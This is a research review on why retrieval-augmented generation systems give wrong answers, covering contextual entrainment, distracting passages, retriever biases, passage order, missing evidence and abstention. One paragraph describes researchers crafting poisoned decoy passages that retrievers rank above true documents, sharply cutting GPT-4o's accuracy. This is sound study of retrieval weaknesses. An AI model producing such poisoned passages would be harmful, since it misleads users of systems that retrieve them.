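A positive Δ means that the context has made the word more likely. Since a word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, a shift of 4 multiplies its odds relative to any word with an unchanged logit by e⁴, or about 55.

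Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, illustrate the measure with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". They put one of four contexts in front of it:

- Related: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." The logit of "Paris" goes up. This is unsurprising, since Paris is a capital too.
- Irrelevant: "The water is warm." The logit of "warm" goes up, although no capital is called Warm.
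- Random: "Calculator." The logit of "Calculator" goes up, and meaning can't explain it.
- False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." The logit of "Munich" goes up, and if the model believes the statement, the logit of "Berlin" goes down.

Niu and colleagues ran experiments of this type on five models with simple facts of fifteen kinds, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. Their averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from 2024, were:

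| Context | Shift in the seen word's logit | Probability of the seen word | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.1 | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | +4.9 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | +4.0 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The shifts are similar in size whatever the context, and in four of the five models an irrelevant context raised the seen word's logit more than a related one did. The related word still ended with by far the highest probability because it started much higher. Similarly, a hard distractor, such as a wrong date in a passage about Lincoln's son, gets roughly the same increase in logit as an unrelated word, but it was already a plausible answer to a question about a date.

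False contexts had a stronger effect than true ones, but "false" means different things in different experiments. Niu and colleagues used false statements about something else, such as "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece. That statement doesn't support "Africa" as an answer. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, the Munich sentence gives a wrong answer to the question itself. If a reader instructed to answer from its documents replied "Munich", it would be following its instructions, and the error would be in the document.

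### The attention heads behind it

Niu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce the effect, focusing on its attention heads. A language model processes text in layers, each with several heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on tokens in one passage leaves less for tokens in others. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the model's running representation of the current one. Information about "Paris" can therefore affect what the model predicts several sentences later.

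Earlier research had identified one type, the induction head, which continues patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This works even for nonsense. If a prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", a model predicts "struction".

Induction could matter a good deal for passages that repeat the question's wording. Suppose a reader has both Lincoln passages and begins its reply with "Abraham Lincoln was born on". The Robert passage contains almost the same words, followed by "1 August 1843". The Kentucky passage has no similar phrase. A head that continues patterns would therefore favour the wrong date. Nobody has shown that readers fail this way on such passages, but it would explain why a passage that closely repeats the question misleads readers more than one that only mentions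 its subject.

Contextual entrainment is different because it needs no repeated pattern. After "calculator" appears once, the model is more likely to produce it again.

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads involved by giving each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B a switch, where 0 removes the head's contribution and 1 leaves it unchanged. Testing every combination would be impossible, so they used a smooth approximation of the switches that could be adjusted gradually, like a model's weights in training. They searched for settings that made the correct word's logit as high as possible relative to the distracting word's, and added a penalty for switching off more heads. They used 80% of the facts for the search, 10% to choose the best result and 10% for the final test.

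For questions about capitals, the researchers found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Other kinds of fact gave between 30 and 110 heads, and the sets overlapped only in part. The figure of 36 isn't firm, because repeating the search for capitals five times gave between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads, so evidently several different sets of heads can do the copying, rather than one fixed set.

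Switching off the 36 heads nonetheless had a large effect. In one example, the context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. Among possible next tokens, the model ranked the start of "Abuja" first, "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. With the heads off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. "Berlin" was not in the prompt, so these heads do more than raise the rank of words the model has seen. In the final test on capitals, the distracting word ranked 1,757th on average without context, 38th with context, and 1,290th with context but the heads off.

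The same change lowered the model's accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by only about three percentage points at most. A small set of heads therefore causes much of the effect, at least in this model. This is the best evidence that the preference for words the reader has just seen arises inside the reader itself.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work from single words to whole sentences and from five models to 26. They measured how much more likely a model was to write a sentence after reading it. In the six models they searched for heads, the average rise per token was 2.02 on a natural-log scale, which makes each token about seven and a half times as likely. They then looked for heads that mattered for many kinds of fact. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, reduced the rise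 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it. Niu and colleagues had stressed that the heads differ from one kind of fact to another, but Liu and Chu's result suggests that shared heads account for about half of the effect.

### Finding an answer without shared words

If readers rely on matching words, they should also struggle when the right passage shares no words with the question. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, checked this by changing a popular test for language models. In the usual version, researchers hide one sentence in a long stretch of irrelevant text and ask about it, often in nearly the same words. *NoLiMa* removes almost all the shared words. For example, the hidden sentence says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer,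 a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

Most models did this easily in short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3%, so it had the knowledge and could make the connection. In texts of 32,000 tokens, its score fell to 69.7%, which was still one of the best results. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3% to 42.7%, and most of the other models also lost more than half their short-text score.

The length of the text contributes to this fall, so two further tests tell us more about word matching. When the question used the hidden sentence's own words, Llama 3.3 70B remained close to perfect even at 32,000 tokens, so it could handle a long text when it had words to match. Modarressi and colleagues also put the question's key word into an irrelevant sentence elsewhere in the text. GPT-4o had kept at least 85% of its short-text score in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but with the misleading sentence it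 did so only up to 1,000. This test resembles the example of the two Lincoln passages.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Small models still have the problem, according to a comparison in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The tasks differ in more than shared words, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a method that alters how the model handles word positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%, with the same text and question. The model must have been capable of finding some of the answers it had missed, which supports the view that the fault lies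 in how the reader processes text.

### When shared words are a good guide

Relying on shared words can be reasonable, because a passage that answers a question usually repeats some of its words. People skim for key words too. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, tested this cue on 50 questions from each of six collections. They marked the sentences a reader needs to answer each question, then tried to predict those sentences with a simple statistical formula that used only word overlap and a sentence's position in the text.

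In the easiest collection, the formula found 80% of the needed sentences, and 62% of its picks were correct. In the hardest, it found 52%, but only 7% of its picks were correct. One question asked for the "2010 population" of a city near an air force station, and "2010" occurred only in the sentence with the answer. A model can get such a question right without working out which city is meant. If much of its training data is like this, there is little pressure on it to learn more than word matching.

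The formula did especially badly in two collections where the question came with extra documents that shared many words with it. A RAG reader is in the same position, because the retriever has already picked passages that resemble the question. That resemblance helps to find five passages among 21 million, but it is much less useful for picking the right one of the five. The habit that this view blames is therefore reasonable, but the reader applies it at a stage where it helps little.

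### From a higher probability to a wrong answer

A word can become far more likely and still be very unlikely to appear in the answer. In the table above, an irrelevant context made the seen word about thirty times as likely, but its probability was still only 0.25%. A related context is more likely to mislead the model. For a question whose logits matched the averages, the correct word would be about 2,400 times as likely as the distracting one without the context, and about 86 times as likely with it. Even with the context, the model would almost always choose the correct word. In the final test on capitals, the correct word ranked first on average with and without the distracting context.

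Related text even raised the correct word's probability from 39% to 47%, probably because it showed the model what type of answer to give. In an example from Niu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but shifted to "Spanish" after a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia.

Liu and Chu let models write freely to check whether their answers actually change. They put a true sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question such as which country Tokyo is in. The accuracy of the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. Versions trained further to follow instructions, which question-answering systems normally use, lost much less accuracy. The average across three such models fell from 80.3% to 76.2%, and one did not get worse.

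Entrainment may not explain all of these losses. The basic version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6% after a true sentence about something else, but only to 29.3% after a false answer to the question itself. If the model were just repeating what it had read, the false answer should have done more harm. Another model lost 27.6 points when the added text was its own earlier answer. The unusual form of the prompt probably disrupted some models' answers. Liu and Chu also counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected words.

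Switching off the shared heads also recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, although it halved entrainment. Across six models, accuracy after a true but unhelpful sentence rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, compared with 77.5% when the prompt contained no such sentence. Most of the loss therefore comes either from the remaining entrainment or from something else.

### From short prompts to retrieved passages

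The entrainment experiments put one short sentence or one word before a simple question, whereas a RAG reader usually gets several much longer passages. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they used no standard RAG datasets, which they considered too hard to control. They argue that an effect that appears even with random words is unlikely to disappear in more structured text. This is a good reason to expect entrainment in RAG, but it doesn't establish how often entrainment determines the answer. The size of the effect also depends on the size of the model.

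A more basic difficulty is that entrainment makes every word in the prompt more likely. If the reader receives both Lincoln passages, the probabilities of "1843" and "1809" both rise, so entrainment alone doesn't explain why the reader would prefer the wrong one. The preference must come from something else, such as the repeated run of words that induction heads respond to, or the reader's greater ease in finding text that matches the question. Entrainment is a better explanation when the right passage is missing. If the reader has seen only one closing date for a bakery called Anna Mae's, entrainment raises the probability of only that date.

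This view may also fit the merged answers in AmbigDocs, because the passages contained every namesake's details, which would have made all of those details unusually likely to appear in the answer. The models that Sakata and colleagues examined could tell namesakes apart internally, but a pull towards every plausible word in the passages might override that distinction when the model writes. This is a guess, since neither group measured entrainment.

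The experiments also define success as the opposite of what RAG requires. Niu and colleagues, like Liu and Chu, asked about facts that a model can recall from training, and counted it as success when the model answered as though it had not read the context. That is right for a question about the capital of Nigeria, but a model asked when an employee joined a firm can't answer from memory. The heads that raise the probability of a misleading date may also raise that of the correct one. Niu and colleagues did find that the altered model could still learn a task from examples in its prompt, so it had not stopped using context. But they did not test whether it could extract a date from a firm's files, which is harder than copying the pattern of a few worked examples.

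## Second view: the retriever supplies the passages most likely to mislead

Contextual entrainment raises the probability of whatever words are in the prompt, and in a RAG system those words come largely from the passages the retriever selects. The second view therefore places the main fault with the retriever. Retrievers rank passages highly when they look like answers, and language models often mistake the same passages for answers. As a result, when a retriever picks passages that don't answer the question, they tend to be the ones most likely to mislead the model.

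### Measuring how misleading a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues devised a score for single passages, the distracting effect. They give a reader one question, q, and one passage, p, that lacks the answer, with their instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" rather than answer from memory. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that it answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The researchers compute the DE as 1 minus the probability that the reader's reply would begin with the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". This takes one pass over the prompt, so the reader doesn't have to write a reply. If the probability is 0.97, the DE is 0.03 and the passage is almost harmless. From here on, "hard distractor" has the researchers' narrower sense of a passage with a DE above 0.8, and a weak distractor is one with a DE below 0.2. Most passages fall into one of the two groups, because readers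 tend to be confident either way.

A passage gets the same high DE whether it misleads the reader or the reader ignores the instruction to abstain and answers from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the DE mainly to compare passages for the same question, since a habit of answering from memory should affect them all about equally. One of their readers, Falcon-3-3B, often failed to abstain whatever it read, so almost every passage got a high DE with it. The DE also measures each passage alone. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) points out that a passage can yield the right answer by itself and still contribute to a wrong one when combined with others.

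### Better search brings worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues ran an embedding search of Wikipedia for each of about 4,700 questions from four datasets, then removed every passage that contained or implied the answer. The average distracting effect (DE) of the remaining passages was highest at the top of the ranking and fell at each lower rank. Adding a reranker raised the average further among the top five, so an irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker rank highly is unusually convincing.

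Another of their experiments suggests what makes these passages convincing. The researchers subtracted the embedding of the correct answer from that of the question, to search for passages near the question but far from the answer. The irrelevant passages this returned were less distracting than those from an ordinary search. One explanation is that a passage misleads most when it contains something of the same kind as the answer, such as another date or film title, and the subtraction makes the search less likely to return such passages. This would also explain why passages like the Robert one misled readers so little.

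In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues measured how often ordinary searches return a hard distractor. They took 500 questions from each of three datasets, searched 27 million Wikipedia passages in four ways, and computed the DE with Qwen 2.5 7B as the reader. The table gives the share of questions with at least one hard distractor among the top results.

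| Search method | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37% | 51% |
| BM25 with reranker | 49% | 60% |
| Embeddings | 50% | 63% |
| Embeddings with reranker | 53% | 66% |

The methods that return more hard distractors also find more gold passages, and on balance they are still better. On a separate set of questions from the same datasets, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51% correctly from BM25's top five passages and 69% from the top five of the embedding search with a reranker. But a retriever's usual scores count gold passages and treat all others as equally worthless, so they don't measure how much those other passages mislead the model.

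*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a score that includes it. For k passages, the score is

UDCG = σ( (1/k) × sum of u⁺ + (γ/k) × sum of u⁻ )

Here u⁺ is the usefulness of each relevant passage, u⁻ is a negative number for each distracting one, and σ is a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets the weight given to distraction, and a value of 1/3 worked well for several readers and datasets. At that setting, three fully distracting passages cancel out one fully useful passage.

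### Do readers agree on what misleads them?

If the passages are at fault, the same ones should mislead different readers. Amiraz and colleagues compared seven readers from three model families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Passages ranked very similarly by distracting effect (DE) across the readers, and the researchers conclude that the effect is largely a property of the passage.

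But passages can rank in a similar order for different readers and still mislead them at very different rates. For a question about the first airbag in a car, one passage about airbag patents had a DE of 0.95 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.00 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All seven readers are open models of the same generation and probably learned from much of the same text, so the similar rankings could reflect a shared weakness as well as a property of the passages.

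### Harm when the right passage is there too

The DE was measured without the answer, so Amiraz and colleagues also tested what happens when the retriever has found the gold passage. They gave readers the gold passage for a question, either alone or with one distractor, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

| Reader | Gold passage only | With hard distractor | With weak distractor |
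|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 73.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 67.1% | 74.1% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 73.7% | 80.4% |

Adding a weak distractor lowered the readers' scores by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and adding a hard one lowered them by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model's score fell least, but a single hard distractor still lowered it by about six points, even though the prompt also contained the correct answer.

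The paper illustrates the effect with the question of which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage gives the answer as *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentions the belief that Willie Nelson's song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but describes it as a popular misconception that is "not actually correct". Given both passages, Falcon 3 3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". It answered correctly when the distractor was instead about other Nelson songs in other films.

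This error is striking, but it's poor evidence against retrievers because the passage didn't come from a search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it when instructed to give a wrong answer with a disclaimer. The passage's DE was 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B and 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that repeats a claim denied in the same sentence has misread the passage, and a better model mostly avoids this.

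Another of their examples supports the second view much better. The question asked when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the right answer is April 2005. Embedding search with a reranker returned a real Wikipedia passage that gives 29 September 2007 as the date when episodes dubbed by Funimation came to the channel. Another English version, by 4Kids, had already aired there. The passage's DE was 1.00 for all seven readers, and Llama 3.2 3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in its prompt. The mistake resembles the confusion between two judges with the same name, except that here the confusion is between two English versions of one series. A person who saw only the Funimation passage might well give the same answer. With both passages available, the word "first" in the question should be enough to identify the right date, so the error here also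 comes partly from the reader.

### A preference for literal matches

The decoy about Assassin's Creed Unity combined several superficial features that embedding retrievers favor. Fayyaz and colleagues also tested each feature separately, using pairs of passages that both contained the answer and differed only in that feature.

To test for literal matching, they varied how the passage spelled a name. One question was "When was Seyhun born?" Both passages gave the birth date of the same Iranian architect, but one called him "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". A retriever that matched meanings would score the two about equally. Fayyaz and colleagues summarised the differences over 250 pairs with a t-statistic:

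t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √250)

A t value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For short names like "Seyhun", t was 14.4 for Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+, two widely used retrievers. The retrievers also gave higher scores to a sentence containing the answer when it stood alone than when more text followed it, and to passages with the answer at the start rather than the end. Passages that repeated the name scored higher too, but this effect was weaker than the others.

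The preference for short passages probably arises because each extra sentence reduces the answer's share of the passage's single vector. Literal matching could matter a great deal when two people share a name. If the right document spells out the person's name in full and a document about a namesake uses the exact form in the question, the wrong document has an advantage. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test that case, since both of their passages were about the right person.

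The researchers also tested how such preferences can affect answers. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly from a document that contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. The researchers then added a sentence with a false answer to the short decoys. The retrievers ranked these poisoned decoys above the document with the true answer every time, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell well below its accuracy with no document. A model told to rely on its documents can hardly do better if its only document is false, so the error here clearly starts with the retriever. However, the researchers built the decoys to exploit the retrievers' weaknesses, so the result shows what an attacker could achieve, not what users normally encounter.

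Many systems have a language model reword the question before searching, which might weaken these preferences. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrievers for four of the preferences and found a significant one in 21 of the 24 combinations. Rewording reduced this to 13 and cut the average t-statistic by 54%, from 8.7 to 4.0. But t also falls when scores become more scattered, even if the average preference stays the same, and the paper found that rewording worked by increasing this scatter. The 54% fall therefore probably overstates how much the preferences weakened. Rewording also failed when the test combined several preferences.

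Embedding retrievers have a further difficulty with names. According to a survey, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), they often capture the type of entity a question asks for, such as a place, but can't separate two entities whose vectors lie close together. They also favour well-known entities over obscure ones, which would put the less famous of two namesakes at a disadvantage before the language model receives any passages.

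A wrong entity does more damage in systems that search several times and use each result to plan the next search. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined such systems on chemistry questions. Sometimes the search settled on a similar but wrong family of compounds, and later searches kept returning to it. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others, counting only questions that the models couldn't answer without documents. Some of this difference may be due to harder questions, which also give a search more chances to go wrong.

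### Why the order of passages matters less in practice

Language models tend to make better use of text at the beginning or end of a prompt than of text in the middle. Developers could exploit this by putting the best passages first or last. In the laboratory, researchers usually test the effect of position by moving one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones. When Cuconasu and colleagues ran this test with four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 79.0% of questions correctly with the relevant passage in second place and 82.7% with it in fifth, next to the question.

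They then moved a hard distractor through the list in the same way, which earlier studies had not done. It was most distracting in the same favoured positions, the ends of the list. Its DE, now measured over the whole list, was between 36% and 44% there and between 28% and 34% in the middle.

With real search results, the benefit of a good passage order almost disappeared. The researchers arranged the top five passages in five ways: the retriever's own order, its reverse, a random shuffle and two orders designed around the reader's preferences. Accuracy ranged only from 74.3% to 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 68.5% to 71.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 71.0% with the random shuffle. None of the four readers showed a statistically significant difference between the shuffle and any other order.

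Cuconasu and colleagues explain this by noting that the retriever ranks gold passages and hard distractors close together. An order that puts the top results in the favoured positions therefore puts both there, and the effects roughly cancel. This explanation fits their data, but they didn't test it separately. Real results also often contain several relevant passages, so at least one is likely to be in a good position whatever the order, and that alone would make the order matter less.

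Their conclusion also slightly overstates the evidence when it says retrievers return passages that reduce accuracy in more than 60% of questions. They found a hard distractor in the top ten passages for that share of questions, but a distractor can be present without changing the answer.

### Finding some of the evidence, but not all

A retriever can also cause errors by leaving out evidence, especially when an answer depends on several documents. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) developed a test that separates errors caused by missing evidence from errors caused by bad reading. In what they call evidence-based generation, a model must give both its answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. For example, the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish, and the evidence, on line 1,284 of a long text, is that a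 character called Stuart has been vegan for years. The model gets full credit only if it answers "Stuart" and cites line 1,284.

To examine retrieval, they used 2,255 questions about a collection of 609 news articles. Answering each question takes two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into passages of 256 tokens and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The top 100 included every needed fact for only 71%.

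Much of the gap between 82% and 19% follows from basic probability. In a sample of 50 of these questions, the top ten passages contained about half of the needed facts. If a search finds each fact half the time, independently, it finds at least one of three facts 87.5% of the time and all three only 12.5% of the time. A search that is moderately good at finding single facts will therefore usually fail on questions that combine them, even if combining facts adds no other difficulty.

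On the same 50 questions, Banerjee and colleagues compared readers that received retrieved passages with readers that received all the needed articles in full, mixed with 20 others. The figures are the share of correct answers when the prompt also asked for citations.

| Reader | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages | All needed articles and 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
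| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The readers could evidently answer most of the questions once they had the material. But each question counts for two percentage points, and with so few questions the margin of error on a single figure is more than ten points. Banerjee and colleagues also stress that the two conditions drew on unequal pools of documents. The retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the prompts in the other condition always included the right ones. The gap therefore reflects the accuracy lost in searching a large collection, plus whatever the readers gained from seeing whole articles. It doesn't show that long prompts beat retrieval on equal terms. The researchers used only one retriever for the comparison, without a reranker or keyword search, so a better one might narrow the gap. A repeat with three open models and 200 questions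 gave similar gaps, between 13 and 36 points when the retriever supplied its top ten passages.

The title's "Not Reading" understates how often the models fail at reading. Even with every needed article in the prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave a correct answer and cited all the necessary lines for only 28% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 8%. When given ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly, but the passages included all the needed facts for only 28% of questions, so it must have reached many of its answers from partial evidence, memory or guesswork.

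Retrieving more passages does not fully solve the problem either. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that longer lists contained the needed passage more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined.

### Passages that have lost their titles

Banerjee and colleagues' other main experiment concerns how cutting documents into passages can remove the information that identifies their source. They took questions about research papers on language technology and identified each paper by adding either an author's surname or two or three words from the title. A paragraph from the middle of a paper usually contains neither, so the retriever has to match a question containing "In Smith et al." with a paragraph that never mentions Smith.

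They first searched about 281 papers using the bare paragraphs. Then they put the paper's title in front of each paragraph before computing its embedding, and searched again. For 200 questions, the share with all the needed paragraphs in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. On the questions that had an answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.61, where 1 is a fully correct answer, and the other four readers' scores also rose.

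This is probably the cleanest evidence for the second view. The experiment changed only what the retriever used to rank paragraphs. The readers, their instructions and their prompt format stayed the same, so the improvement must come from better retrieval. The result may also understate how much better retrieval can help, because half of the cues were authors' surnames, which the titles don't contain. Still, better retrieval didn't close the whole gap. GPT-5 scored 0.76 when it received eleven whole papers, including the right one.

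The same loss may have contributed to the mistake about the Ontario bakery, if the system had separated the news of the closure from the part of the page that mentioned Illinois.

Adding information about the document can also make retrieval worse. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) tested a related method in which each passage's embedding also includes information from the surrounding document. This generally helped retrievers find the right passage in a large collection but made it harder to find it within a single document, perhaps because the embeddings of that document's passages became more alike. A title wouldn't have helped with *One Piece* either, since the gold passage and the distractor came from the same Wikipedia article.

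### Wouldn't a careful reader abstain?

One could reply that a distractor, by definition, doesn't contain the answer, so a careful reader would notice that and abstain. A bad retriever would then leave users without an answer rather than give them a false one.

Some readers do behave roughly like this. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia and the pages it cites, and encouraged them to say "I don't know" where appropriate. The table compares questions whose top five results included every needed document with questions whose top five lacked at least one.

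| Reader | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 55.4% | 15.5% → 18.1% | 1.8% → 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.8% → 38.4% | 26.3% → 35.3% | 1.9% → 26.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% → 29.7% | 20.3% → 18.3% | 10.0% → 52.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.2% → 33.3% | 25.7% → 36.6% | 4.1% → 30.1% |

When documents were missing, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 27 points, almost entirely because it abstained rather than answering wrongly. Do and colleagues conclude that leading models are already reliable readers and that developers should concentrate on the retriever. The weaker models were worse at avoiding wrong answers, which rose by about ten points for two of the four in the table.

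The share of wrong answers is also less reassuring when it counts only the questions a model answered. GPT-5's answers were wrong 16% of the time when it had every document and 25% when it didn't. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 27% and 48%. A fifth of the questions contained a false premise, which even GPT-5 caught only about half the time, so error rates on ordinary questions should be lower. But users have more reason to doubt an answer given after a failed search, and the answer may not show that the search failed.

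Abstaining also leaves answerable questions unanswered. In the experiment with research papers, five leading models each received either eleven whole papers or the best three paragraphs from the same papers. They declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given the paragraphs, compared with 13% to 18% when given the whole papers. Declining was reasonable, since the needed paragraph was often missing, but only better retrieval could have given the user the answer. Abstention also made retrieval look better than it was, because a refusal counted as correct on questions with no answer. This nearly hid the difference between the two conditions in the overall scores.

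Readers may also abstain at the wrong moments. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products with 3,000 answers each. Apart from questions that the testers had planted to have no answer in the documents, the product CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times, and in 89% of those cases its search had returned no citations. It gave only 64 wrong answers, and 98% of them cited sources. Correct answers presumably cited sources too, so the second percentage alone doesn't show that the sources caused the errors. Together, the figures suggest that the product abstains mainly when its search returns nothing, and much less often when the search returns text that looks relevant but doesn't settle the question.

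The retriever isn't responsible for every error. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) classified 100 failed answers from an assistant for technical documentation. The retriever had missed the relevant text in only 19 of them. Far more often, the model had the text but gave an incomplete answer or got a command, field name or version number slightly wrong. The classification doesn't show whether the retriever had also supplied a distractor in those cases, so distractors may have caused some of these errors.

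Amiraz and colleagues showed that training on hard distractors makes readers more resistant to misleading passages. A reader's response also depends on the developer's instructions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* attributes the risk in commercial products mainly to their policies on whether to answer or decline when the evidence is weak.

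## Third view: the measured effect of noise depends on the test and the instructions

A language model can lose points on a test even when no passage has misled it. A length limit may cut off its answer, or it may obey an instruction to abstain, and the passages in the prompt affect how often each happens. Some researchers therefore attribute part of the reported effect of noise to the way the tests work, rather than to the model or the retriever. Their best evidence comes from a surprising result about random passages and a later attempt to reproduce it.

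### Random passages that seemed to help

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues gave four small readers the gold passage for each of 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, then added either random passages or hard distractors, here in the broad sense of highly ranked passages without the answer. To save memory, the researchers stored each model parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. They told the models to answer in at most five tokens and cut off every answer after 15. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained one of the listed answers word for word.

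They also varied the position of the gold passage. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, which scored 56.4% with the gold passage alone.

| Added passages | Gold last, next to the question | Gold in the middle | Gold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hard distractors | 39.7% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| 14 hard distractors | 41.2% | 22.8% | 25.8% |
| 2 random | 50.3% | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| 14 random | 58.6% | 33.7% | 35.3% |

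Hard distractors lowered accuracy in every position. Random passages usually lowered it too, but adding a dozen or so raised it slightly when the gold passage came last. In the same arrangement, the MPT model's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon 7B's only fell.

The best-known figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from another experiment, in which the reader got ordinary search results with no guaranteed gold passage. With the top four passages from an embedding search, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding fifteen random Wikipedia passages raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the starting score. Adding Reddit posts instead raised it to 27.9%, and adding strings of random words raised it to 26.3%. Random words contain no information, so the gain can't depend on what the added text is about. The starting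 score was also strangely low, because at least one of the four passages contained the answer for 47.8% of the questions, and the reader missed most of those answers.

Cuconasu and colleagues offered a tentative explanation based on how attention heads spread their weights over the prompt. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −(sum of aᵢ × log aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i. H is 0 when one token gets all the weight, and log n when n tokens share it equally. Earlier research had linked very low entropy to degenerate output. Adding random passages to the gold passage tripled the entropy, so the extra text might have kept attention from becoming too concentrated. The researchers said they could not settle the question. The measurement is weak evidence because a longer prompt gives a head more tokens to spread its weights over, so entropy would probably rise whether or not the answers improved.

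Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, looked for the same benefit and did not find it. They gave Mistral 7B five gold passages per question, then added five others. Correctness fell from 50.7% to between 39.7% and 43.5%, depending on how similar the added passages were to the question. This does not quite refute the original finding, because they put the added passages between the gold passages and the question, and random passages had also harmed Llama 2 in that arrangement. They also tested Llama 2 7B on questions from the same Google collection, where it scored 80.9% with gold passages only, compared with 56.4% in the original experiment. The two tests differ in their passages, prompts and scoring, but such a large gap suggests that something in the original set-up lowered the model's score.

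### The reproduction

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first repeated the main experiments under the original settings and got nearly the same results. Llama 2 scored 56.5% with the gold passage alone, 58.7% with fourteen random passages added, and 42.8% with one hard distractor. The researchers then changed the settings in steps, always using random passages and keeping the gold passage next to the question.

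Under the original prompt and token limit, three newer models (Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5) did best with the gold passage alone. Adding fourteen random passages lowered their scores by 2.6 to 7.3 points. Llama 3 8B appeared to benefit from random passages, scoring 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added.

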